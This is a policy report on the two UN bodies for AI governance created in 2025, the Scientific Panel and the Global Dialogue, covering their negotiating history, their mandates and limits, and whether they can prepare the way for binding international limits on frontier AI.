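# The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as groundwork for binding limits

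## What are the two UN bodies, and what is a binding limit?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) are two United Nations bodies that deal with non-military artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created both on 26 August 2025. The Panel's members assess scientific evidence about AI, and the Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern it. Neither body can make rules that states must follow. Their founding text is the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also called resolution 79/325 or the 2025 resolution. Governments had promised to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy from September 2024.

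The Panel has forty experts, who serve in their personal capacity and so answer to no government. Their main task is to write one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", in the words of the 2025 resolution, meaning they may set out what research shows about a risk but may not tell governments what to do about it. The General Assembly voted to appoint the members in February 2026, and their three-year term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 (Minkara, 2026). The Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The United Nations (2026) released the Panel's Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

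The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Companies, universities and civil society groups take part alongside governments. Each Dialogue has its own two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who pick the main topics. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

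### What would count as a limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" separates a system that can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs from one that only reads X-rays. A few companies in a few countries build the systems at the frontier. Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, review the evidence on general-purpose AI as a whole, a wider category that takes in the frontier. (Their report and the Panel's have Bengio in common and are easy to confuse. The states at the first AI summit commissioned his earlier series, and the UN merely named a representative to its advisory panel.)

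The 2025 resolution refers only to artificial intelligence in general and never uses the phrase "frontier AI". A system at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years, so anyone drafting a limit has to choose between a fixed measure, which will become outdated, and a body with authority to revise the measure, which governments may be reluctant to create.

A binding limit is a rule in international law that obliges states to forbid, cap or set conditions on some development or use of AI. It applies to companies only once their own governments have turned it into national law. A company's voluntary promise is not a binding limit in this sense, nor is a law that one country passes on its own. Three hypothetical cases illustrate the range.

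One kind of binding limit is a ban on a single use. For example, each party to a treaty would make it a crime to use an AI system to design a dangerous pathogen. Such a ban is short and leaves most of the industry alone, but compliance is hard to check because the forbidden act may be one person typing questions into a widely available program. Many people would want to start by banning the use of AI systems to decide on a nuclear launch, but that is outside the remit of both UN bodies because the UN General Assembly confined them to the non-military domain.

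Another is a cap on training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while producing a model. To a first approximation,

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds of training.

To use invented but not unrealistic numbers, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations. A cap of 10^26 would forbid that training run, and a cap of 10^27 would allow it. Such a cap is attractive because chips and the electricity they use are physical, so inspectors can count them. But developers find ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a cap that blocks a model one year may allow an equally capable model a few years later.

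The last is a duty to have a model tested before release. A state would bar its developers from offering a new model to the public until an outside evaluator had examined it for specified dangers. The effect of this duty depends almost entirely on how it is drafted. Somebody has to decide what counts as failing, and a rule about release does not cover a model that the developer is already running internally.

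All three need verification, which is how parties check that the others comply. The evidence comes from criminal investigations for the ban, chip counts and power records for the cap, and access to the model itself for the test.

### Which texts can carry one

Governments produce many kinds of text about AI, and the titles are a poor guide to their legal force. Five kinds matter here.

| Text | Who settles the wording | Whom it binds |
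|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution | UN member states, by consensus or by vote | No state, apart from some internal UN matters such as the budget |
| Summit declaration | The governments that endorse it | No state, unless they intended a treaty |
| Co-Chairs' summary | The two chairs of that year's Dialogue | Nobody |
| Treaty | The states that negotiate it | The states that consent to it, once it is in force |
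| Security Council decision | At least nine of the Council's fifteen members, with no veto | All UN member states |

Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the General Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations about it. It has firmer powers over the UN itself. Member states must pay the share of the budget that the Assembly assigns them (Article 17), and the Assembly may set up subsidiary bodies (Article 22). It could therefore create the Panel and the Dialogue by resolution, but it could not order a government to restrict an AI model that way. Resolutions still carry political weight. *UN System, Explained* (Better World Campaign, 2025) gives the example of the Assembly's repeated votes since 2022 to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine and call for its troops to leave, although the Assembly had no power to compel a withdrawal.

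Whether a declaration is binding depends on what the governments intended. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, drafters often choose the word deliberately to show that they are stating aspirations rather than taking on obligations, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992. But the 1984 "Joint Declaration" between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. The Department of Justice Canada describes ordinary declarations as having political or moral force, and states do not sign or ratify them. A government that ignores one may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law. Some provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did come to bind states as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they accept them as law. But custom forms slowly, which makes it a poor way to limit systems that change as fast as frontier AI.

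A Co-Chairs' summary ranks below both. Under the 2025 resolution, the two chairs draft it, and no government has to approve the result. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an abstract of the 2026 summary, the chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence" in what others said. The Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings", a list of priorities for AI governance. The list will need the assent of states but will not be a treaty.

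The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law". States first adopt a text, which at an international conference requires two thirds of those present and voting, unless they choose another rule. Adopting the text does not bind any state to the limits in it. Each state then decides whether to consent, usually by signing the treaty and later ratifying it, which formally confirms its consent internationally. Between signing and ratifying, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Once the treaty is in force for a state, that state must carry it out in good faith and may not use its national law as an excuse for failing to do so.

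Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty places no duties on states that stay out of it. This is probably the most important rule for the whole subject. If 150 governments ratified a cap on training computation, a government that declined would have no duty under it, even if the world's largest data centres were on its territory. A state can join with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some clause, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. A treaty can also be binding without anyone enforcing it. Under Article 60, the standard remedy for a serious breach is that the other parties may suspend or end the treaty. For a cap on AI, that would let everyone else exceed the cap too, so the drafters would want a better remedy, such as trade measures or shared access to chips.

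Governments that cannot yet agree on a limit sometimes begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later treaties called protocols. The usual example, also given in the Treaty Collection's guide, is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. This method makes later treaties simpler and faster to make, but it also lets a state join the framework and attend every meeting without ever accepting a protocol.

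Only the Security Council can bind states that have not agreed to the particular measure. When states joined the UN, they promised under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, it can call on them under Article 41 to cut trade or communications with a country. Any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. The leading AI developers are in China and the United States, so this route too works only if the governments whose companies a limit would restrain do not block it.

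### Who has to agree

The UN has universal membership, and each of its 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly and no veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting. Under Article 18 of the Charter, "important questions", including recommendations on international peace and security, need two thirds, which would be 129 votes if all 193 states voted. In principle, the Assembly could therefore recommend a cap on training computation even if every state with a frontier developer objected, but the recommendation would not bind those states.

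The UN General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for students who simulate UN meetings. Consensus means that no state formally objects, so the text passes without a vote. It is weaker than unanimity, because a government may dislike several paragraphs, let the text pass and explain its reservations for the record. A single state can end consensus by asking for a vote, but a majority can still adopt the text, so an objector has bargaining power but no veto. Diplomats spend hours trying to avoid a vote because a resolution is only a recommendation, and governments that voted against one are less likely to act on it. The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution without a vote, which is evidence that no government minded the two bodies enough to force one, but not that governments were enthusiastic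 about them.

The Dialogue is open to any UN member state. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN and Co-Chair of the 2026 Dialogue, called it a universal forum, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. In an invitation-only forum, the host or a core group chooses who attends. France, for instance, brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into talks among advanced economies in the summer of 2026, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts. Twenty governments can usually agree on a text faster than 193, but governments that had no part in writing it have less reason to sign. Resentment at being left out is part of the Dialogue's appeal. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* treats the choice of the first chairs, El Salvador and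 Estonia, as an effort to shift influence away from the Western states that have dominated such meetings.

The main rival forum is the series of AI summits that governments hosted at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Switzerland is due to host another in Geneva in 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

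Supporters of the UN have made large claims for it. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) has a chapter titled "Why the UN Must Lead on Global AI Governance". The chairs of the first Dialogue more cautiously called the UN a "distinctive convening platform" because of its universal membership. Can two bodies that only assess and discuss prepare the way for binding limits on frontier AI, by giving governments a shared account of the risks and a habit of negotiating over them? If so, is a forum open to every state a better place for that work than the summits, given that a limit has little effect without the few states where companies build these systems?

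## Where did the two bodies come from?

In September 2024 an expert group made seven recommendations for governing AI. Two of them, a scientific panel and a policy dialogue, were already in a draft of the Global Digital Compact, and that same month governments promised to create both. They then spent most of 2025 arguing over the details. Under several drafts, governments would have negotiated a declaration or a resolution on AI governance, but the text they finally adopted is less demanding.

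### An expert group and its count of the left out

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in their personal capacity, as the Panel's members now do. The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), eleven months later. The report represents a majority consensus, so individual members may not agree with every line.

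The members based much of their case for involving the UN on a count of which of its 193 member states had joined each of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G20's AI principles, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. These 118 include 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but only one of the 23 in the Eastern European group and none of the 29 in the Western group.

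The first of these figures means little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement and only G7 members could have joined them all. The 118 is more informative, since joining just one initiative was enough to keep a state out of that count. The Advisory Body did leave out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, and it did not count membership of the European Union or the African Union as participation. Including the UN texts would have made the number far smaller. The count is therefore good evidence that most of Africa and Asia had no part in the AI principles that governments wrote outside the UN. It is weaker evidence about limits on frontier AI, because hardly any of the 118 states has a company that builds such systems.

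### What became of the seven recommendations

| What the Advisory Body recommended | What had come of it by late August 2025 |
|---|---|
| A scientific panel with an annual report, quarterly digests and ad hoc reports on new risks | The Assembly created the Panel, with an annual report and optional thematic briefs |
| A policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could also share serious AI incidents | The Assembly created the Dialogue, once a year, with no mention of incidents |
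| A standards exchange, with a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems | The 2025 resolution has no exchange, though the compatibility of governance approaches is a Dialogue topic |
| A network of training centres offering expertise, computing power and data | The 2025 resolution has no network and encourages UN agencies to draw on the two bodies in their own training work |
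| A global fund for AI, to help countries that lack computing power and data | No fund existed, but the idea was still in discussion |
| A global framework for AI training data | The 2025 resolution has no framework, and open data is a Dialogue topic |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | The UN had a small office for digital technology in general |

The two ideas that came through are the cheap ones. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, describe how thin the money was for the rest. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has a central role in running both the Panel and the Dialogue, had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. The Secretary-General had published a report on voluntary ways to finance AI training in poorer countries, and a global fund was one of the possible mechanisms. (Manger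 works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, though she wrote in a personal capacity.)

The standards exchange is probably the most serious loss for binding limits. A duty to test models before release needs an agreed test, and the exchange would have kept a register of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems. The Advisory Body complained that standards bodies had no agreed definition even of "safety". Those bodies are still working, but the two new UN bodies have no mandate to reconcile the results.

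### Why the experts did not ask for an agency

The Advisory Body also considered a much stronger institution, with the authority to monitor, verify and enforce, but decided against recommending it. Its members cited the practical difficulty of building large international institutions and proposed a network of small ones with light support. If risks became "more acute" and the stakes rose, they wrote, "such calculations may change", and AI might need the stronger institution. They pointed to the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which governments made as those weapons became more powerful.

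This position is sensible but hard to act on. The Advisory Body's executive summary sets no threshold, such as an incident of some size or a level of capability, at which governments should start building the stronger institution. The Panel is the obvious candidate to supply evidence about the risks, but the Assembly later barred it from prescribing policy, so governments would still have to judge when the risks had become acute enough.

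### The Global Digital Compact

The UN credits both the expert Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Diplomats were negotiating the Compact while the Advisory Body was still at work. *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, from the civil society digital policy project CADE, reports that the Compact's first full draft already included an international scientific panel, an annual dialogue and a Secretariat office for digital technology. The Advisory Body's final report therefore backed ideas that governments were already negotiating.

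States adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. As the UN General Assembly later recalled, they agreed "to establish a multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel" and to "initiate a Global Dialogue" on AI governance. They left the terms of reference to a separate negotiation.

Two earlier Assembly resolutions also contributed to the two bodies. Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024 dealt with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems for sustainable development, and resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024 with cooperation on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions. The South Centre's *Global Digital Compact* (2025) calls them the first truly global efforts "towards the regulation of AI at the UN". That overstates what they do, because both are non-binding recommendations. But the Dialogue uses much of their language. Its list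 of topics begins with "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, followed by capacity gaps, and its stated purpose is to help AI serve sustainable development and close digital divides. Restraining the most capable systems is at most implied by the first topic.

### Seven texts in six months

In November 2024 the Assembly's President, Philémon Yang, asked the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez Hernández and Maritza Chan Valverde, to lead the negotiation, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They first met the other delegations about it on 17 January 2025. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that they issued a paper of "elements" in February, a first ("zero") draft in March and four revisions between May and July.

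| Text | Who chooses the Panel's members | What the Dialogue leads to | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements paper, 28 February | A selection committee oversees open nominations | "Non-binding outputs" | The Assembly may review the structure |
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | A Co-Chairs' summary | The Assembly is to review both bodies |
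| Revision 1, 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A summary, and a declaration for the Assembly to adopt | Same |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Assembly appoints 40 people from the Secretary-General's "closed list" | Summaries, and a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact | Same |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Same, without the word "closed" and with at most two members per nationality | Summaries, and a separate resolution on AI governance | The Assembly may decide whether the terms of reference continue |
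| Revision 4, 17 July | Same, but with at most two per affiliation and no cap on nationality | Summaries, and a negotiated declaration | Same |
| Adopted text, 26 August | Same, with caps on both nationality and affiliation | Summaries, and agreed "common understandings" | Same |

#### Who picks the scientists

States and the Secretary-General were competing for control over the Panel, and the zero draft favoured the Secretary-General. His 20 appointees would have set the research agenda and overseen every report, while the 40 people elected by the Assembly would have contributed to the work, as CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) explains.

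The first revision instead added a "Plenary on AI", which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes as a subsidiary body of the Assembly that would have met twice a year, elected half of the selection committee and commented on the Panel's work. Of everything in the drafts, the Plenary came closest to a standing body of governments for AI, which would be a natural place to begin a negotiation. The second revision dropped it less than three weeks later, and from then on the drafts had the Secretary-General propose forty names and the Assembly appoint them.

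The cap on nationality means that Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the forty seats. The fourth revision capped only affiliation, so they could have held many more if they came from different universities and companies. That revision also dropped an instruction to give "due consideration" to people nominated by governments, which the adopted text restored. The later drafts and the adopted text require candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, which the UN General Assembly's second revision only encouraged.

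#### What the Panel may look into

The Panel's scientific task shrank during drafting. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) envisaged "horizon scanning", early warnings about fast-moving technologies and some targeted research by the Panel itself. By June the task was to synthesise and analyse existing research. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) points out that the June draft also added a requirement that the annual report be non-prescriptive. The Panel could still use a thematic brief to give an early warning, but it is not required to do so.

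#### The military exclusion

The Advisory Body had imagined the UN's disarmament office contributing to the policy dialogue on the regulation of military AI. The February elements paper did not mention military uses. In June, the second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution described the Compact as covering the "non-military domain", which described the earlier agreement more than it restricted the new bodies. The third revision applied the restriction to the resolution itself, and the fourth extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue". The adopted text keeps that wording.

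Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary from a human rights group, objected even to the mild version in the second revision, because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. The objection is especially strong for frontier AI, where a company may sell the same model to hospitals and to an army. The exclusion concerns AI "for military purposes", so a general-purpose model does not fall outside the two bodies' remit merely because an army could use it. But a government that does not want to discuss a capability, such as finding flaws in other countries' computer networks, can now argue that the subject belongs in another forum.

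#### From a declaration to common understandings

The Dialogue's output changed in every revision. Each draft from May to July provided for governments to agree on a text on AI governance, but the drafters kept changing its form and timing. The most ambitious wording came late, in the UN General Assembly's fourth revision. Under that draft, the diplomats in charge of the Compact's review would have held "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", which companies and civil society groups could then have endorsed.

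Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) sent this draft to all delegations on 17 July under a silence procedure, by which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. At least one government presumably objected, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025) comes with a fifth revision, dated 1 August, that replaced this draft.

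The published record does not name any objector, but comparing the fourth revision with the adopted text gives a fair idea of the complaints. The adopted text replaced "negotiations" with "consultations". It dropped the declaration, kept only its intended content, the "common understandings", and gave the task to the Co-Chairs of the 2027 Dialogue. It also dropped the endorsement by companies and others, and restored government nominations to the Panel and the cap on nationality. Most of these changes would suit governments that wanted a weaker commitment on substance and more control over appointments.

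Governments were wary of a negotiated text, and so was Global Partners Digital, a civil society group. It had urged in June that the Dialogue should "stay away from purely state negotiated outcomes", for fear that states would shut everyone else out. That position is awkward for civil society groups that also want binding limits, because only states can conclude a treaty that sets them.

The change made no legal difference, since a declaration of this kind would not have bound anyone either. It did matter in practice, because governments find out what others will accept by negotiating wording line by line, and this leaves a text that a later treaty can build on. The adopted resolution still says that the Co-Chairs will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings". If the 2027 Co-Chairs take "agree" to mean producing a text that governments have accepted, they can recover a good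 part of what the July draft offered. A list of themes that nobody disputes would be little more than a second summary.

#### The review clause

All the drafts tied the future of both bodies to the high-level review of the Compact, in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Under the second revision, the Assembly "shall" review them. From the third onwards, it "may" consider and decide on "the continuation of the terms of reference". The review thus became optional, but more threatening to the bodies, because its subject changed from how they are doing to whether they should continue. The clause sets no expiry date, so governments that want to end or shrink either body will have to win a decision to do so.

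### Which states wanted what

The published drafts do not record who asked for which change, so most attributions are inferences. The best-documented pressure came from the Group of 77 and China, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN. In mid-June Global Partners Digital reported that the group had declined to support the second revision. The group wanted member states to have primacy in AI governance, and it wanted institutions to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

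The third revision of the UN General Assembly's text came out a week later, with wording closer to what the group wanted. The previous draft had only the words "capacity gaps" in its list of topics. The new one added a full clause on access to AI applications and skills in high-performance computing, and a paragraph on the UN agencies' part in capacity-building. The timing and the group's later statements are consistent with the group having influenced these changes. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group at the adoption, named capacity-building and meaningful participation as its core priorities and said that it had shown "considerable flexibility".

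At the same meeting Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said that the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and a place in the Dialogue for participants other than governments. The final text included something for both sides. The Secretary-General draws up the list of Panel candidates, though governments may nominate people for it. Companies and civil society groups may speak in the Dialogue, but the consultations on common understandings are between governments. No country claims credit for the military exclusion in these statements, so attributing it to any one of them would be a guess.

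The developing countries bargained for access to the technology and a part in decisions about it, and the Europeans for independent science and an open forum. Neither bloc described its priorities in terms of limits on frontier AI, though some delegations may have had limits in mind and thought it unwise to say so. On the public evidence, the two bodies came out of a bargain about inclusion, so anyone who wants to use them as a step towards binding limits will be asking governments for something most of them did not agree to.

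### Did the United States sponsor the resolution?

The President of the UN General Assembly submitted the draft of the 2025 resolution, A/79/L.118 of 18 August 2025, according to the Assembly's record. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* describes the resolution as sponsored by the United States and co-sponsored by 123 countries, but this appears to be a mistake. The longer article by Mishra and Manger, which shares much of its text, does not make this claim. The most likely explanation is a mix-up with resolution 78/265, which the United States put forward in March 2024. The difference matters because US sponsorship would mean that the country with the most to lose from limits on frontier AI had itself proposed the two bodies.

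The American delegation's actions on 26 August 2025 are more telling. It let the text on AI pass without a vote, even though it was plainly willing to stand alone that morning. At the same meeting, it asked for a recorded vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions.

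## What may the two bodies do, and what may they not do?

The text that passed that morning has a short preamble and twelve operative paragraphs, the numbered clauses in which the Assembly creates something or instructs someone.

| Paragraph | Whom it addresses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Panel | Creates it and sets its tasks |
| 2 | Candidates and members | Requires them to disclose conflicts of interest and take part in the work |
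| 3 | The Secretary-General | Requests an open call and a list of forty names |
| 4 | Participants in the Dialogue | Creates it, with a purpose and seven themes |
| 5 and 6 | The organisers | Fix its length, format and first venues |
| 7 | The Assembly's President and the Co-Chairs | The President appoints the chairs, who pick the main topics and write a summary |
| 8 | The 2027 Co-Chairs | Tells them to consult governments on common understandings |
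| 9 | UN agencies | Encourages them to use the two bodies' work in helping countries build AI skills |
| 10 | The Secretary-General | Requests staff support within existing resources |
| 11 | States, companies, foundations and other donors | Encourages donations |
| 12 | The Assembly | Allows a decision on whether the terms of reference continue |

Paragraph 11 contains the only direct request to governments or companies, which is for money. A company that ignores a question from the Panel breaks no rule, and neither does a government that stays away from the Dialogue.

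### What the Panel may do

Under paragraph 1, the Panel's assessments consist of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Its members may collect what universities, companies and public institutes have published, compare the results and judge which to trust. They have no mandate to run their own experiments, and no clause lets them enter a data centre, demand a company's records or test a model. They may "consult informally with external experts", possibly including a developer's staff, but those experts have no duty to answer. If a company has an unreleased model that can help design a pathogen, the Panel will know only what the company or someone else chooses to reveal.

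This means the Panel cannot act as the inspector for any of the limits described earlier, but it can still supply background figures. According to the Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. These are outside researchers' estimates. They help show which governments a cap on training computation would affect, but nobody could use them to enforce one.

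The annual report must be "non-prescriptive," but it can still describe what a policy would do. The Preliminary Report states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, which is a finding. Adding that governments should therefore cap training computation would have been prescribing policy. An estimate of how many of last year's models a given cap would have covered would help negotiators a good deal without recommending the cap, and nothing in the 2025 resolution forbids it.

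Nobody is responsible for keeping the Panel within its limits. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The Panel's Co-Chairs may brief the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", so governments can complain about a report, but they don't vote on its contents. If the Panel exceeded its limits, it would risk losing support in the Assembly more than it would risk a legal penalty.

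Thematic briefs are the Panel's quickest tool. The resolution clumsily provides for one annual report "including thematic briefs", as if the briefs were chapters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page instead describes briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues" as part of the Panel's continuing work, and the members may write one whenever they think it necessary. For frontier AI, where a yearly report can be out of date within months, this discretion is probably worth more than the report. But briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, as Tony Oweke points out in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, so a government that dislikes one will find it easier to dismiss.

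#### Who may sit on it

Each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Paragraph 3 allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bars employees of the UN system, but not employees of AI companies. Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the Panel, whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The affiliation cap limits only how many members can come from any one firm.

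Paragraph 2 deals with this by requiring candidates to declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep their declarations up to date. But the Assembly did not require anyone to publish the declarations, and it set no procedure for acting on them, such as keeping a member out of a chapter on their employer's products. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the report came without any declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Confidentiality is therefore not unusual in itself, and the larger gap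 is that the founding text does not designate anyone to review the declarations.

The gap soon mattered, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed companies the Panel assesses. The allegation does not show that anyone altered a finding, but paragraph 2 gives the UN no standard for deciding whether a tie is acceptable, so each case will be a matter of argument. Panel members do have the legal status of experts on mission, and the UN's general regulations for such experts cover conduct and accountability.

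The resolution also omits most of the Panel's working rules. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how to prepare and approve reports and how to handle conflicts of interest. According to Oweke, the Panel's two Co-Chairs and up to three Vice-Chairs have to work out such rules themselves. They had little time to do so, because the members first met in March 2026 and finished the Preliminary Report about three months later, after one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty online meetings.

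### What the Dialogue may do

Paragraph 4 makes the Dialogue a platform "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned". The UN General Assembly listed seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different governance approaches
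- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The word "including" comes before the list, so the chairs may add other themes, though they hardly need to in order to discuss limits on frontier AI. A duty to test models before release would fit under safety, and a shared threshold for that duty would fit under compatibility. The last theme, openness, works against such limits. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so a government that wants tests before release will also want some say over open models. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* (2025) calls the clause on openness promising but incomplete, because open tools can widen access to AI but can also make its weaknesses worse without safeguards.

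All seven themes serve the Dialogue's development purpose, so a government that does not want to discuss restraining developers can argue that the Dialogue exists to spread the technology. The Assembly listed safety first, which weakens that argument, but debating it can still take up much of a short meeting.

The meeting is also short, at two ordinary UN working days, or about twelve hours. If each of the 163 countries at the first Dialogue had spoken for three minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than eight hours. Paragraph 5 also requires time for presenting the Panel's report and for thematic discussions, and it does not mention a negotiating session. This gives unusual influence to the Co-Chairs, who identify the main topics and write the summary, the only regular output. Two chairs who care about frontier AI could give it half the programme, and the next pair could drop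 it.

#### Paragraph 8

Only one clause requires governments to try to agree on anything. Under that clause, the 2027 Co-Chairs must consult governments on common understandings about "priority areas" for AI governance. The chairs must take account of earlier summaries and of contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups. The result goes to the review of the Global Digital Compact and "to further discussions".

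The Assembly did not specify whether "agree" requires consensus, who would adopt the text or what happens if the consultations fail. It gave the task only to the 2027 chairs, so later Dialogues have no such duty. "Priority areas" suggests a list of subjects rather than measures. If governments named the testing of frontier models as a priority, that would help anyone proposing a treaty on it, but it would not commit them to test anything.

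### The exclusion of military AI

The Assembly put the military exclusion in the preamble, where a resolution normally gives its background, but worded it as a limit on scope. The United Nations treats it as one.

António Guterres has described the remit more loosely. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked him in February 2026 about the use of AI in Gaza, he called the weaponization of AI a major concern and hoped that the Panel would clarify which technologies exist and how people use them, according to the United Nations transcript. He added that the Dialogue could then discuss how to minimise the risks. Taken literally, he was describing work that the resolution excludes. His answer cannot widen the mandate, so it is better read as a hope than as an interpretation of the resolution.

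Discussions of military AI take place elsewhere. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, scheduled a conference on AI, security and ethics in Geneva for 18 and 19 June 2026, less than three weeks before the Dialogue met in the same city. UNIDIR's *Call for financial contributions* (2026) shows that it too was seeking donors. The separation seems likely to last, because a draft resolution on AI governance that an Assembly committee approved in November 2026 again concerns only non-military uses, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports.

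The military exclusion matters more for some binding limits than for others. It matters little for a ban on using AI to design pathogens, because the Panel and the Dialogue can still discuss terrorists and other criminals. It matters much more for a cap on training computation, because the same chips can train a civilian or a military model. If the cap applied only to civilian work, a government could avoid it by declaring a data centre military. The two bodies cannot properly examine that loophole. Treaty drafters could, because resolution 79/325 does not bind them, but they would have no Panel assessment of the military side to start from.

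### Staff and money

Under paragraph 10, the Secretary-General is to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates". In UN practice, this means the Assembly assigns the work without adding to the budget. The timing was poor because the UN was already making large cuts to its workforce. According to the Global Solutions Initiative, the Assembly's advisory committee on budget matters had recommended in December 2024 that the Compact's institutions be financed in phases.

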